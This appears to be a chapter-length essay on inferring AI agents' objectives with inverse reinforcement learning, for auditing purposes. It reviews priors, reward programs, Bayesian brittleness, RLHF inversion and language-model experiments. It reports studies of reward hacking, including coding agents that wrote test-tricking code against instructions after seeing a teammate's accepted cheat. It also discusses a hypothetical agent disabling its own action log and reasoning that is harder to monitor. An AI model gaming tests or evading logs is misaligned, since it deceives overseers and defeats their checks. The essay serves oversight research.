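Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their method combines a prior over rewards with the probability that an agent with each reward would have taken the recorded actions, and returns a probability distribution over rewards. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a form in which the prior treats the reward of every state and action as an independent draw. This implies that we can infer nothing about a robot's reward for one office from learning that it values the office next door, which is implausible for most objectives.

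Ng and Russell's early algorithms penalised the absolute sizes of the rewards. According to The Gradient, this favours rewards that are zero in all but a few states. The penalty amounts to a prior with a sharp peak at zero. It suits a robot that is rewarded only at its destinations, but not one that also receives a small negative reward for every step. The penalty doesn't help in the maze with red doors, because it is the same however a positive weight is split between "door" and "red".

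Many methods assume a prior without stating it. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that most earlier IRL algorithms can be described in a Bayesian framework as searches for the most probable reward. Maximum entropy IRL without a penalty on the weights corresponds to a flat prior, under which a weight of a million is as plausible as a weight of 1. The share kept is then 1 for every combination of features, which is equivalent to dividing by H. Hong and colleagues note that practitioners nevertheless prefer maximum entropy IRL to Bayesian IRL because it handles large problems better.

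The entropy bonus is an assumption about behaviour, not about which rewards are likely. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a family of such bonuses, known as *policy regularisers*. With any of them, each reward has exactly one best policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain every behaviour, as it can under plain optimality. With the entropy bonus, an agent with a constant reward would choose its actions at random.

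However, Jeon and colleagues prove for the whole family that potential shaping still leaves the best policy unchanged, so the bonus doesn't determine the reward. For β = 1, their basic solution is R = log π, which sets the free function f to zero. This gives the parcel robot a reward of −1.25 for using the desk, when the true reward is 1.

The choice of bonus can greatly affect what we infer from rare actions. One alternative is *Tsallis entropy*, under which the best policy may drop poor actions altogether. In a simple version with two actions, the gap in value is twice the difference between their probabilities. If an agent takes the worse action one time in ten, we infer a gap of 1.6, compared with 2.2 under ordinary entropy and β = 1. If it takes the worse action one time in 1,000, we infer 2.0 instead of 6.9. The Tsallis formula doesn't divide by small probabilities, so counting errors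 have little effect on the inferred gap. But an agent with a gap above 2 never takes the worse action, so we can't tell from its behaviour how much larger the gap is.

Priors can also link several agents or tasks. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use structured priors to express how closely the tasks or experts are related. They also put a prior on how close to optimal the agent's policy is, which they consider more natural to specify than a prior on the reward. Sharing data in this way helps when each record is short, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual agent towards the group, which is a drawback for an auditor. Suppose 50 similar agents have a weight of about 1 for following a safety rule, and one has a weight of 0. If that agent's estimate is set halfway between the group average and the value its own data suggest, it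 comes out at about 0.5.

An engineer restoring photographs can measure S from other photographs. The equivalent for AI systems would be to measure the preferences of many trained agents, as Brown and Young did in small mazes. I doubt we could learn much about a language model from these measurements, but they would at least replace a guess with data for agents like those measured.

### Rewards written as programs

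A newer approach restricts rewards to computer code. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour, and prompts it to write Python functions that score expert states highly and the others poorly. The system keeps the best functions, shows the language model cases they scored incorrectly, and prompts it for improved versions. It can also train an agent on the best function and add that agent's behaviour to the negative examples.

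The search's prior comes from what a language model tends to write, which is code about doors, keys and colours, with conditions that resemble tasks people set. There is no explicit penalty for length. Where this prior matches the real objective, the search needs much less data. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task. When Sapora and colleagues trained a single agent on many tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE's reward and 95% with the true one. A neural-network method called GAIL reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

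GRACE's failures are more interesting for an auditor. In a task about opening two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. In a task about moving two balls to opposite rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Both rewards left out a condition, and random behaviour rarely comes close enough to success to show that the condition matters. Sapora and colleagues found that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone looking for a hidden exception to an otherwise ordinary objective would have to know which example to supply.

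Code has the advantage that people can read the assumptions in it. One published program rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone. It counts the task as complete once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer hasn't started. If it finds no duration in the instruction, it defaults to one minute.

The comments in a reward program can misdescribe the code. In the program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the comments describe a bonus for negative values of the first two measurements, but the code subtracts twice the size of each measurement, so it penalises negative and positive values alike. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for Hopper still scored 95 to 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward, so a reward can evidently be good enough for imitation even when the explanation attached to it is wrong.

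Restricting rewards to programs also rules out some objectives. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", which is hard to express in code because the program would have to recognise a cat in an image. If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no amount of data will recover it.

### Rare goals that look absent

Suppose a software agent likes to switch off the log of its own actions, with a weight of 3, but can do so in only one choice out of 25,000. A record of 1,000 choices has a 96% chance of containing no such opportunity, in which case the posterior mean for the weight is exactly the prior mean, 0. A report that lists only the estimated weights will then show 0 for switching off the log, just as it will for a feature that the agent ignored in a thousand direct tests.

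The two cases differ in how wide the posterior is. With the same prior as before and an estimate of 0, these are the chances that the true weight is above 1.

| Feature matters in | Chance that the weight is above 1 |
|---|---|
| Every choice | Practically zero |
| One choice in 250 | 8% |
| One choice in 25,000 | 16% |

The last figure is almost the same as the prior's 16%, so we have learned almost nothing from the record. Even if the opportunity arises once and the agent takes it, the posterior mean rises to only 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.91.

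Reporting the posterior's width is necessary, but a narrow posterior may reflect a narrow prior. If the prior standard deviation σ were 0.1 instead of 1, the posterior standard deviation for the feature that matters once in 25,000 choices would also be 0.1, and the observer would seem very sure that the agent doesn't care about its log. An auditor should therefore also report the share of the raw estimate that remains after the prior shrinks it. In this approximation, that share equals the proportion by which the data have reduced the prior variance, so a share near 0 means the reported width comes almost entirely from the prior.

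Uncertainty is also useful for deciding what to do next. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the posterior over rewards. It can then train an agent to do well even under the less favourable rewards that remain plausible, and can start the next demonstration from the state that should reduce the uncertainty most. In the log example, an experimenter who offers the opportunity in half of 1,000 choices raises e from 0.00004 to 0.5. For a weight near 0, the share kept rises from 1% to 99%.

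### Can a small modelling error reverse the conclusion?

The posterior's width is meaningful only if the behavioural model is right. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that an arbitrarily small change to a model can lead to almost any conclusion when the data are continuous and precise enough.

In their example, we want to estimate the average of an unknown distribution of numbers between 0 and 1, and we have one very precise observation, 0.5. Model A has a parameter between 0 and 1, and a higher value shifts the distribution towards 1. If we consider all parameter values equally likely beforehand, we estimate an average of 0.5. Model B is the same, except that when the parameter is below 0.999, the probability density in a tiny interval around 0.5 is a billion times lower. The observation is then almost impossible unless the parameter is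 above 0.999, so we estimate an average close to 1. A similar change would bring the estimate close to 0.

Hong and colleagues' agent that overrates a tiny interval around the recorded action works in much the same way. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that a sufficiently small change in the model changes the posterior only slightly. This result and the apparently opposite one are both correct because they measure the size of the change differently.

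Owhadi and colleagues fix the unknown parameter and compare the two models' probability distributions over all possible data. By this measure A and B are almost identical, because the gap is tiny. Sprungk fixes the observed data and compares the log-probabilities the two models give them, averaged over the prior. At the observation 0.5, these differ by log(10⁹) ≈ 21 for 99.9% of parameter values. A and B are therefore far apart by this measure, and Sprungk's theorem allows the large change in the conclusion.

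An auditor can't easily check either kind of closeness. Comparing a model's predictions with an agent's behaviour tests the model only for the objective the agent has. Sprungk's measure also requires the probability of the same record under other objectives. Calibration agents with different objectives could help, but only if they plan like the agent under audit.

Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. A single choice between two actions is such a case, but small errors can add up over a long record of choices. Suppose we compare two objectives, and our model misstates the probability of each recorded action by 1% under both. If the errors always favour the same objective, then after 1,000 choices they change the odds by a factor of 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million. If they point in random directions, the factor is typically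 only about 1.6.

Sprungk's bound also becomes weaker as evidence accumulates. It contains the factor 1/Z, where Z is the likelihood averaged over the prior, scaled so that the best-fitting parameter has a likelihood of 1. In our Gaussian approximation with e = 1 and an estimate of 0, Z equals the posterior standard deviation divided by the prior one, so 1/Z is about 16 after 1,000 choices and 158 after 100,000. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds and conclude that posteriors generally become more sensitive as they concentrate. A longer record of choices therefore makes the observer both more confident and more dependent on having the right model.

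Owhadi and colleagues note in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that the problem doesn't seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method, so giving up Bayes' rule would probably not help. They suggest using coarser models when information is limited, and checking whether data simulated from the fitted model resemble the real data. They also show that some sensitivity is unavoidable. No modelling error could mislead us if every candidate explanation gave the data the same probability, but then we couldn't learn anything from the data.

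One practical compromise is to include the modelling error in the noise. Suppose we think that unmodelled habits shift the apparent weight of a feature by a random amount with variance b, which doesn't shrink as the record grows. The share of the raw estimate that we keep becomes

σ² / (σ² + 1/(nβ²we) + b)

With σ² = 1 and b = 0.1, the share never exceeds 0.91 and the posterior standard deviation never falls below 0.30, even after a million choices. Without this allowance, the standard deviation after a million choices at e = 1 would be 0.002. We can't estimate b from the record itself, so we have to use calibration agents.

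## Experiments that infer the objectives of language models and AI agents

Language models are convenient calibration agents because researchers can train one on a reward they have chosen, infer a reward from the text it writes, and compare the two. The most common way of training chat models also helps, because it almost completely determines the behavioural model in advance.

### Training that stays close to a reference model

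In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a *reference model* that already writes sensible answers. A second network, the *reward model*, has learned from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. The developers adjust the language model so that it scores higher, but they penalise it for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x, they maximise

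(average reward R(x, y) of the responses y) − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained model's probability for each response, π₀ is the reference model's, and the KL divergence is the trained model's average of log(π/π₀). (Papers usually write β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β in this notation.)

To find the best policy, let

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(βR(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this for R and substitute the result, the objective becomes

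(1/β) log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two policies are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, and the reward behind it is

R(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term is an unknown constant for each prompt, much like the free function f. It can be ignored when a user supplies the prompts, but not when an agent's actions determine what it reads next, because the constants represent how good it is to end up in one situation instead of another.

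For example, a reference model might ask a clarifying question 1% of the time and otherwise answer immediately. If it asks 10% of the time after training with β = 10, the formula gives asking a reward 0.24 higher than answering immediately. An observer who used the ordinary Boltzmann model would consider only the 10% rate, and would infer that asking has a reward 0.22 lower than answering immediately.

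Penalised training removes several difficulties in inferring objectives. The developers write the behavioural model into the training objective and set β in their code. A whole response counts as one action, so nobody has to guess how far ahead the agent plans. Anyone with both networks can compute π and π₀ for any response, including one the model would write once in a billion tries. This avoids the counting errors that make rare actions hard to measure.

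The formula is linear in the logarithms. A reward difference of 1 between two responses changes the difference in their log ratios by β, so H is β for every such difference and 0 for the constant. A strong penalty means a small β, so inverting the formula amplifies any error in the log ratios.

### When the formula gives the wrong reward

The derivation assumes that training has reached the best policy, but developers may stop earlier. If every log ratio had reached the same fraction of its final value, the inferred reward would only be too small by a constant factor. But ordinary gradient ascent changes the log ratios unevenly. In a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for each response, the first small step changes each score in proportion to π₀ × (R − average R), so the scores of rare responses hardly change. The last column shows the rewards the formula would give after that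 step, rescaled so that the common good answer gets 1 and the ordinary bad one gets 0.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good answer | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Rare good answer | 1% | 1 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary bad answer | 48.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare disastrous answer | 0.1% | −5 | 0.49 |

The disastrous answer looks nearly as good as the rare good one because training has barely affected either. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training that shifts common answers also shifts rare answers that resemble them, though not necessarily by the right amount.

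Training can also fail to sample a rare response. If the reference model would write something once in a million responses and training draws 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the reward model never scores it. The formula still returns a number, which depends on how training on other responses happened to change the network. So even an auditor who can measure tiny probabilities exactly may learn little about the reward for actions the model almost never takes.

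A wrong reference model causes a different error. Suppose an outside auditor has only a version from before an earlier round of fine-tuning, and that round made some answer five times as likely. The auditor will add log 5 / β, or about 1.6/β, to the answer's reward, although the later training never rewarded it.

### Telling two models' answers apart

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply the formula using only samples of text. They give a network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the reference model, and train it to score the trained model's response highest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response is the trained model's is proportional to its π/π₀, because the other factors cancel. The best possible score is therefore log(π/π₀) plus a constant, which equals β times the reward plus another constant.

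The experiments used versions of Llama-2-7B trained with five existing reward models, and each was repeated with three random seeds. The rank correlation between the inferred and known rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the ordinary correlation was 0.86 to 0.91. The paper's introduction claims a correlation of at least 0.89 in every configuration, which is higher than the detailed results support. The inferred and known rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84 to 88% of cases.

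Going from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs of responses raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but neither 100,000 pairs nor a larger network improved it further. An ordinary correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, so something other than counting error seems to set the limit. Possible causes include incomplete training and, if the correlation pools responses to different prompts, the undetermined constants.

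Beigi and colleagues also trained a new model on the inferred reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained model. The new model won 48% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Plain imitation of the original's answers reached 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the new model without first producing a separate reward, did best with 49.6%, so good imitation is poor evidence that a method has found the right reward. The new model also matched the original less closely by KL divergence than by win rate. The divergence was 0.024 for the new model and 0.046 for the untouched reference model, so by that measure the inferred reward closed only about half the gap.

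The method is mainly intended to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. The researchers break the inferred reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They then flag the features that contribute unusually much to the reward in about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. For a model with a bias towards long answers, they flagged 22 features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats.

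A score built from the flagged features ranked a hacked response above an unhacked one 86 to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking. The training reward did so 68 to 72% of the time. Simple rules generally did worse, though response length reached 79% for the length bias. The system learned what to look for from labelled examples, although Beigi and colleagues write that it found these patterns without being told. They acknowledge in their limitations section that an auditor needs some idea beforehand of what hacking looks like.

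The experiment put few limits on the type of reward, since the network could learn any pattern that distinguished the two models. The researchers had trained the models in the way the formula assumes, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the behavioural model is wrong. It also included no new situations in which the inferred and true rewards might have differed. The only unfamiliar tasks were two standard ability tests, used to check that the new model had kept its knowledge.

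### Two small models and toxic language

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small language models less toxic, the 70-million and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia. They then inferred a reward from pairs of texts, one toxic and one non-toxic. Their method fitted a linear score to features from the original network so that the non-toxic text scored higher by a margin, with an extra penalty whenever the toxic text scored higher.

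On 500 test sentences, the inferred reward classified 84.2% correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger, both slightly better than the reward used in training. For an audit this is a warning sign, because a faithful copy of an imperfect reward should reproduce its mistakes. The inferred reward is probably accurate partly because the texts had already been sorted by toxicity, which revealed what the reward was about.

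The researchers then trained new models on the inferred reward. As a control, they included a reward inferred from models whose RLHF had gone badly. The table gives the share of toxic continuations on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| RLHF with the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| RLHF with the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
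| RLHF with a reward inferred from a badly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result is clear for the small model but not for the larger one. The larger model's original training had reduced toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs, leaving the inferred reward little effect to reproduce. In the control, the reward inferred from the badly trained small model was right only half the time, no better than chance, which shows that the method depends on the trained model's behaviour.

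Joselowitz and colleagues also found the expected ambiguity. They saved 60 versions of the inferred reward during fitting. Eight of the better ones classified sentences about equally well but assigned them quite different values. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Because there were only two kinds of text, much of this difference amounts to a change of scale and an added constant. The researchers see the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. That makes sense for training a new model, but choosing the most convenient version doesn't tell an auditor which one the existing model follows.

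They changed the wording of some sentences and found that adding toxic words lowered the inferred reward, while removing them raised it. The inferred reward therefore applies to new sentences within a known subject. Neither they nor Beigi and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed model of how the agent chooses is wrong.

### Adding uncertainty

Several of the same researchers worked on a Bayesian method that returns a range of rewards instead of one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, again compare a detoxified model with its original version, but label each text only by the model that wrote it. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The probability that the trained model wrote the first of two texts is

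1 / (1 + exp(−α(R₁ − R₂)))

The formula for penalised training implies this when there is one text from each model and α equals β. The method is therefore close to that of Beigi and colleagues, but it uses a linear reward and one reference response instead of four.

The inferred reward picked the trained model's text in 75% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and in 77% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. Even the true reward wouldn't reach 100%, since the two models often write similar things. In a second experiment, which used a reward for helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. Inferring this reward didn't require knowing its type, but the text features had to be able to express it.

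Bou and colleagues split the texts into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They trained new models on the posterior mean. The model from the first round avoided toxicity by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models from the second round on wrote coherent text and were about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. More evidence therefore improved the estimate, at least for training new models.

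They also came closest to testing new situations. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the inferred reward was more uncertain for the resulting texts. A score based on the posterior variance ranked an altered text above an unaltered one 86 to 88% of the time, while an ordinary toxicity classifier was near chance. An auditor could use such a score to decide which inferred rewards to distrust. However, the language models had learned from the same kind of penalised training that the inference assumed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would work if the behavioural model were wrong.

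### Does a shrinking posterior identify the reward?

Bou and colleagues measure progress by the *log-determinant* of the posterior, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. They interpret a steady fall as evidence that the reward is becoming identifiable. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five, while the accuracy on pairs was 76% and 75% respectively.

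The fall looks large because it is summed over all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so if each has one weight, a fall of 701 is 0.34 per weight, and the typical variance shrank by 29%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives all at once or in five parts, so if both procedures used the same texts, the approximation or the fitting must have caused the whole difference. If the single round used fewer texts, the fall shows that more data narrows a posterior, which happens even when part of the reward can never be identified.

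Mazes where only the doors are red illustrate this, because the features "door" and "red" always occur together. Each feature's weight has a prior variance of 1, and 1,000 choices provide 250 units of information about the sum of the two weights. Adding this information to the prior precision gives a posterior precision matrix with 251 on the diagonal and 250 elsewhere. Inverting it gives each weight a posterior variance of 0.50.

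Bou and colleagues use a *factorised* approximation, which treats all weights as independent. The exact posterior here is a long, thin ridge, because the sum of the two weights is nearly certain but only the prior constrains their difference. Two independent bell curves can't form a slanted ridge. The fitting method heavily penalises probability placed off the ridge, so the approximation shrinks to fit within the ridge's width, giving each weight a variance of 1/251, or about 0.004.

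| Quantity | Exact posterior | Factorised approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Variance of the sum | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Variance of the difference | 2 | 0.008 |
| Log-determinant | −6.2 | −11.1 |
| Log-determinant with five times the data | −7.8 | −14.3 |

Both log-determinants keep falling, although the observer learns nothing about the difference. The factorised version also hides this by making the difference look as certain as the sum.

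Using the result as the next prior makes the problem worse. Suppose the true weights are 0.4 for doors and 0 for redness. After the first round, the observer estimates 0.2 for each. Suppose the second round has blue doors, and its 1,000 choices carry 250 units of information about the door weight alone. Exact updating now gives 0.40 for doors and 0.00 for redness. The factorised version gives 0.30 and 0.20, because factorising discards the fact that a higher weight for doors implies a lower one for redness. It also gives the redness weight a standard deviation of only 0.06, so the observer seems to have strong evidence for a preference that doesn't exist.

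Bou and colleagues list the linear reward, the fixed text features, the small models and the use of a classifier in place of human judgement among their limitations, but they do not list the factorised posterior. They come closest to addressing it when they report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. They take this correlation, together with the shrinking posterior, as evidence that the variance reflects real ambiguity in the reward.

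Both quantities grow when a text's features have large values, so the correlation between them can be high even if the approximation misses unfamiliar combinations of features. In the maze example, the approximation assigns a variance of 0.008 both to a change that raises both features and to one that raises the first and lowers the second, whereas the exact variances are 0.004 and 2, respectively.

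The size of this effect in the real experiment depends on how strongly the text features are correlated. A full covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has about four million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle, so the researchers could compare the two versions directly. They could then report the directions in which the data hardly reduced the prior variance.

### Is there one stable objective?

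All three reconstruction experiments compare a model before and after training on a single reward. A deployed model has gone through many kinds of training, and its behaviour may not follow one set of preferences in every context.

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that psychologists developed for polite speech. In the model's scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves, for example, one star out of five, and asks how it was. The speaker chooses among eight descriptions, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The value of each description is a weighted sum of how informative it is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The model treats the speaker as Boltzmann-rational.

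The researchers estimate β and the weights together. Behaviour alone does not determine the scale, so they set it by assuming that the weights are shares of a fixed total and that each extra star counts as one unit of good feeling. Across three families of commercial models, the average β was between 3.5 and 6.2, so the estimated values clearly influenced the choices in this setting.

Instructing the models to be informative, to be kind or to balance both changed the estimates in the expected direction, and more strongly than the same instructions change estimates for people. This is a modest calibration test, since the researchers knew which goal they had assigned. When the models reasoned before answering, the balance they projected also shifted towards informativeness. On held-out choices, the fitted parameters had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at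 random. Random parameters are a weak baseline, and comparison with a rival explanation of the choices would have been a harder test.

Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models through training with two sets of feedback and two algorithms. Most of the change in the weights came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the algorithm. An auditor who knows only the final training reward would miss the starting model's influence. The researchers caution that the goals come from studies of people and may not best describe a language model. They also note that their approach doesn't easily extend to open-ended text.

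A prompt can therefore change the apparent objective without any change to the network, but other features of a situation should not. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected the grids in their navigation task, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected how well the language model, GPT-OSS-20B, performed, as we would expect if it were trying to reach the goal. However, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and when two routes were equally short and one contained a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. "Reach the goal" is a good summary of its behaviour on these grids, but a more accurate one would include a weak attraction to keys, which we could not detect from its behaviour on grids without them.

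*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a much larger dependence on context, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to trick the test could pass it. The instructions forbade such code. Agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the code, 94% of the agents that saw this record cheated too, although the model's weights were the same.

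With β = 1, an observer would infer from the solo records that cheating was worth 2.6 less than the honest alternatives, and from the team records that it was worth 2.8 more. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved much like the first when working alone but very differently in teams. It followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times that an accepted cheat was in view.

The agents' preferences need not have changed. Vaid offers two explanations, and both correspond to errors in the observer's model. One is that agents take the accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is permitted, which would change their beliefs. This explanation is supported by the finding that adding one line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Information about what the system accepts also seems to affect cheating when agents have no code to copy. Solo agents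 whose instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams with an empty record, whose instructions omitted that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68.

The other explanation is that the agent learns from the record about a method it hadn't considered, which would enlarge its choice set. Many agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record, and an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the cheating rate among solo agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Both mechanisms probably contribute.

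An objective like "follow the rule unless breaking it seems acceptable" could explain much of the behaviour in both settings. But the solo records contain hardly any information about the part after "unless", so any estimate of that part would come from the prior. Vaid's experiments cover one kind of task, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of them, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in practice.

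### Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural records may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing goal of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is a concern that outputs and written reasoning will reveal less because models do more of their processing without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

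Internal evidence acts as a second measurement with a different H. In the maze with red doors, the difference between the two weights keeps its prior variance of 2 however many runs we observe. If a reading of the network's activity measured that difference with an error variance of 0.5, the posterior variance would fall to 1/(1/2 + 1/0.5) = 0.4. Even a noisier reading would bring the variance below 2.

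Distinguishing unusual preferences from mistaken beliefs can also help. Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small network that reads another network's internal activity, to reconstruct the grid as the language model represented it. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An observer who assumed that the model had an accurate map would have tried to explain these moves as randomness or preference.

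That figure is probably too high, because in an open grid two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by luck. Overall, the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the single most likely reconstruction. The reconstruction did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as right.

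Vaid used a probe to examine the permission explanation in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, while those that saw the same cheat without the label scored 0.35. This fits the idea that seeing the cheat changes what the model represents as permitted, but the two confidence intervals overlap, so the effect of the label is uncertain.

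Newer methods can address more than one question at a time. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. According to Lindsey, investigating unwanted behaviour often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision, and a translation could suggest answers that no one had thought to build a probe for. A translation can be fluent and plausible but wrong, so it needs to be checked against other evidence.

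One such check is to change the network's internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of this activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing activity in a single layer, at positions like those their probes read, had no effect. The probes had found information about the map, but the experiment did not show whether the model uses that information to choose its moves.
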